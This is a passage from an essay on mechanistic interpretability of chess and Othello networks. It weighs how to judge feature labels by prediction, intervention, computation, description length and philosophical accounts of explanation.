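| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that features become less interpretable with depth. The decline is steep at the stricter threshold, but there is no steady decline at 0.90. Many late features therefore have an approximate rule but not an exact one. An approximate rule may still be of little use to a person, because a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings, and Zhang considers most of the rules in layer 5 too complicated to understand.

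The scores may also be too high, because Zhang built the trees from samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases. A rule that catches 99% of active cases and wrongly flags 1% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the feature is active only 1% of the time, half of the cases the rule flags are false alarms, and its F1 is 0.66. Rates this low are typical here. In layer 3, transcoder features that are ever active are active about 1.4% of the time on average.

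To find out why some features had no good rule, Zhang also tried random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. Only the forest exceeded 0.90 for 13.3% of transcoder features and 7.7% of SAE features. Neither method exceeded 0.90 for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features. Zhang attributes these failures to facts missing from the list.

That is plausible, because the list records which discs the current move flipped but apparently not which discs each possible next move would flip, which the network needs to predict legal moves. Zhang suspects that most of the unexplained features in layer 4 compute flips. The list also describes only the game so far, whereas some features in the last layer of BT4, the Leela network, are easiest to describe by the move the network prefers. Adding the network's own move probabilities to the list would show how much of the apparent decline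 comes from describing late features in terms of the board.

### Changing the position

McGrath and colleagues set a stricter standard for interpreting AlphaZero's factors. They consider an interpretation definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input. They report that the interpretations they highlight hold in most of the randomly selected positions they published, but they did not run such interventions, so by their own standard these interpretations are still hypotheses.

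Interventions can distinguish between descriptions of a feature that fit ordinary positions almost equally well. Suppose a feature seems to detect a castled white king on g1. Castling also puts a rook on f1, so "rook on f1" would predict almost the same activity. Moving the rook to e1 while leaving the king on g1 separates the two descriptions. If the feature switches off, the king label is wrong, even if its precision and recall were high.

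The test also needs edits that should not affect the feature. If the feature changes in 90 of 100 positions when the king moves, but also in 60 of 100 when an unrelated pawn moves, it may respond to almost any change.

Chess concepts are entangled, so it helps to test a feature with several edits to the position. For example, moving the knight, the king or the attacking bishop, or blocking the bishop's line, can each make "the knight is pinned" false. These edits have different side effects, so if the feature switches off every time, the loss of the pin is the most likely reason.

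### What the network computes

Two descriptions of a feature can agree in every legal position but imply different computations. One of Zhang's SAE features in layer 0 perfectly fits the rule "nobody has played on square 8". Square 8 starts empty and discs never leave the board in Othello, so the feature fits "square 8 is empty" equally well. Checking whether anyone has played there requires only the list of moves, which is the network's input, while "square 8 is empty" suggests that the network computes the state of the board. The first description seems more likely this early in the network, but settling the question requires tracing the feature back to its causes.

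*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also matches the network's activations at each layer.

With Zhang's sparse models in place, the network's accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%. Zhang infers from this that any unexplained features reflect the network rather than a fault in the sparse models. But Zhang trained the sparse models to keep the move predictions correct with few active features, not to match the original activations. They could reach the same predictions in a different way, so some of the unexplained features may come from the sparse models rather than the network.

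### What the feature does

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria, adapted from work by Jacqueline Harding, to decide whether an activation represents a property. The activation must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. To test the third criterion, a researcher inserts the information when the property is absent and checks whether the network behaves as if it were present.

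In the clearest experiment, Zhang swapped the activations of two transcoder features in layer 0, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18", after a move on square 32. The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The later layers therefore used the edited features as a record of the move, which supports both labels. However, Zhang ran all six of the thesis's interventions on a single game, so they don't show how reliably such labels hold.

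A feature's effect needs testing even when its label predicts its activity well, because some accurately labelled features in the robot policy π0.5 had the opposite effect to the one their labels suggested.

### How long can a description be?

A list of all 150 active squares would be perfectly accurate but would explain nothing. One way to measure whether a description does better is to count bits. Picking out k squares from n takes

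log₂(number of ways to choose k squares from n)

bits, if every choice is equally likely. For 150 squares out of 6,400, this is about 1,021 bits. With the description, one has to list only its errors. It takes 190 bits to identify the 80 false alarms among the 200 predicted squares, and 270 bits to identify the 30 active squares among the other 6,200. The total is 460, so the description saves about 560 bits. It is worth having if stating it takes fewer bits than that, or about 70 characters at 8 bits each. More positions would increase the saving, so they could justify a longer description.

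Now suppose someone adds an exception, such as "unless the piece is defended". This removes 60 false alarms but also 20 correct predictions.

| | Original description | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Squares predicted | 200 | 120 |
| Correct predictions | 120 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Bits needed to list the errors | 460 | 491 |

The new description has a higher F1 score, but the old one takes fewer bits, even before counting the length of the exception. Listing a missed square takes many bits because it could be any of more than 6,000. Two reasonable measures of accuracy can therefore rank the descriptions differently.

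### Four accounts of a good explanation

In the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine four accounts from the philosophy of science into a list of explanatory virtues. They regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true as well as convenient.

On the Bayesian account, a good explanation E gives a high probability to what happened. It gains further credit for connecting several observations, which they measure as

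log₂[P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose two late features are both active in the same half of all positions and inactive in the rest. An explanation that gives them a common cause assigns a probability of ½ to both being active, while two separate explanations assign ½ × ½ = ¼. The common cause is therefore worth log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit per position. This favours explaining groups of features together, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi think most current methods neglect.

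The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria for a good scientific theory. Fruitfulness here means success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was proposed, which is close to requiring that a description work on new positions. Simplicity is harder to define. It could mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

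The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score,

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

and count an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. The exception in the example above therefore isn't an improvement, because it adds to the complexity and makes the errors more expensive to list. By contrast, a label such as "attack on the king, broadly understood" is easy to stretch over any counterexample. One practical problem is that nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so researchers need a substitute.

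Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from premises that include a general law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, while "everyone on this school board is bald" may be true by coincidence. Similarly, White may have castled in all 50 positions someone has examined for a factor, even if the factor has nothing to do with castling. Interpretability has few laws so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a network's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

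### The factor that marks good moves

In McGrath and colleagues' example, the factor that seems to mark good moves is strong on d2, where the opponent's queen is undefended. One could make this label exact by restating the network's output:

G(s) = sum of p(m) over all moves m that end on square s

If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to capturing the queen with a bishop and 0.1 to capturing it with a rook, G(d2) is 0.8. If the factor's weight closely followed G in thousands of positions, the description would be accurate, short and easy to apply to new positions. But it wouldn't explain why the network gives those moves high probability. Anyone using it would also have to run the network first, so they would be predicting the factor from the same move probabilities that the factor was supposed to help explain.

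"Good" could also mean good according to a stronger player. The two meanings apply to different moves when the network makes a mistake, as when BT4 preferred a pawn capture on g7 to checkmate on h7. In such positions, a factor that follows the network's preferences should be stronger on the square of the preferred move, while one that follows actual move quality should be stronger on the square of the checkmate.

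Tracing the factor's effect could also show that it isn't the source of the move probabilities. AlphaZero's policy head scores each move using only its starting square, so a factor that marks d2 in the last block can't directly raise the score of a bishop move to d2 from another square. A factor that marks d2 in an earlier block could, if later blocks carried the information to the bishop's square.

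Finding out why the moves are good requires changing the position, for example by replacing the queen on d2 with a pawn, defending the queen, or pinning the bishop that attacks it. If the factor's weight rises and falls with the material White can win, "captures that win material" is a better label for these cases, because it gives a reason and can be checked without running the network. Quiet moves may be good for many unrelated reasons. The factor would then summarize other results, and the explanation would have to include the earlier features that contribute in each position. "Good move" fairly describes such a factor's role, but it doesn't explain the choice of move.

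### A concept nobody can state

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines may have learned its concepts from examples, without any description. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that communicating these concepts may require new language, and they avoided that by relying on the players' ability to generalise.

If the players did learn a concept, it meets the usability requirement even though no one has stated it. It is less clear whether they understand it. In the philosophical work that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on, a person understands something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A player who finds the right move but can't give a reason would have a skill without this kind of understanding.

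Researchers can still test a concept without a description for prediction by using a trained player as the detector. They could show the player new positions, some with the concept and some without, and ask which ones have it. If the player picks 20 positions, including 12 of the 15 that have the concept, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.80, as in the earlier example. Two players trained separately should also make similar choices. If they don't, they have probably learned different things.

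The puzzles could not measure precision, because every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts being taught. A player who tried to apply a concept in every position would not have scored any lower. Adding positions where the concept doesn't apply would show whether the player knows when to use it.

A written description is also useful because other people can criticise it, a program may be able to test it on millions of positions, and researchers can use it to predict which edits should switch the feature off. To test an unstated concept, researchers have to train a person to recognise it and then ask them about each position.

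### Old words, new words or a mechanism

Some researchers think that existing human concepts are enough to explain a feature. The best argument for this is that people usually explain a new idea using old ones, even if it takes a long description. Familiar terms also come with agreed tests, so two chess players can settle whether a knight is pinned. Zhang's decision trees apply this approach by building every description from a fixed list of facts. They also show its weakness, because they find no good rule for some features and produce rules that nobody could follow for others.

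Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machines' concepts. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but they think people can't communicate well without short terms they can combine. Been Kim is also an author of both AlphaZero studies.

The length of a description depends on the vocabulary available. Suppose an idea takes 500 bits to describe and appears in the labels of 20 features. Repeating the description in every label takes 10,000 bits. Defining a new word once and then using it in each label takes 740 bits, with 500 for the definition and 12 for each use. A feature that seems complicated today could therefore have a short label once chess players have the right word.

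They also argue that new words reduce confirmation bias. If someone labels a feature "king safety", readers will assume that it matches what players mean by the term. With a new word, readers remember that the network's concept may differ. This is a real risk in chess, as Stockfish's handwritten king safety score and its neural network rate different positions as dangerous.

As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new words that people can use in prompts. One of them stands for the model's own standard for a good response. Like the label "good move", this word lets people refer to the standard and collect examples of it, but doesn't explain it. They acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. There also seems to be no experiment yet in which chess players learn new words for AlphaZero's concepts and use them consistently.

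Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead argue that a valid explanation in their field must describe a mechanism, referring to real parts of the network and tracing an unbroken chain of causes. Their best argument is that without the causal steps, an explanation can be a plausible story that happens to fit the outputs. But a proposed mechanism can also be wrong. They cite a case in which two groups of researchers proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same network, and both appeared valid.

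Hewitt and colleagues object that more detail doesn't always bring understanding. Researchers already know every calculation a network performs, and they have mapped the complete wiring of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans but can't explain how it works. This is a good argument against demanding every detail, but a weaker one against Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who agree that the right level of detail depends on what the reader knows and wants to do.

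Some concepts may also be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and they conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand everything important in such networks. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts taught to the grandmasters as alien but learnable, although under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition a concept that people can learn is not alien. An unexplained factor from a late layer is weak evidence of an alien concept, because the factorisation may be poor or people may lack a word for the concept.

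### Which requirements for which purpose?

The requirements conflict mostly because people want explanations for different reasons.

| Purpose | What matters most | What one can often do without |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the network is in a certain state | Prediction | Computation |
| Changing how the network plays | Effect | Brevity |
| Teaching chess players | Usability and brevity | Computation |
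| Explaining why the network prefers a move | Computation and effect | Brevity |
| Claiming that the network has a concept new to people | Prediction, response and computation | Usability |

The label "checkmate target" is easy to remember but omits most of the information needed to explain why BT4 missed the checkmate. The 200 features in the traced pathway contain much more of that information, though no player could use them during a game. A one-sentence summary of the pathway is easier to teach, but it describes the computation less accurately.

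Claims that a feature represents a new concept need the most evidence. A feature can look new because its label is too vague, because it mixes familiar concepts, or because the list of known concepts is incomplete. Using the label to predict the feature's activations, and testing it on edited positions, can expose a vague label. Tracing how the network computes the feature can reveal familiar concepts within it. Whether people can use the concept matters less here, because a network could have a new concept that no one has learned yet.
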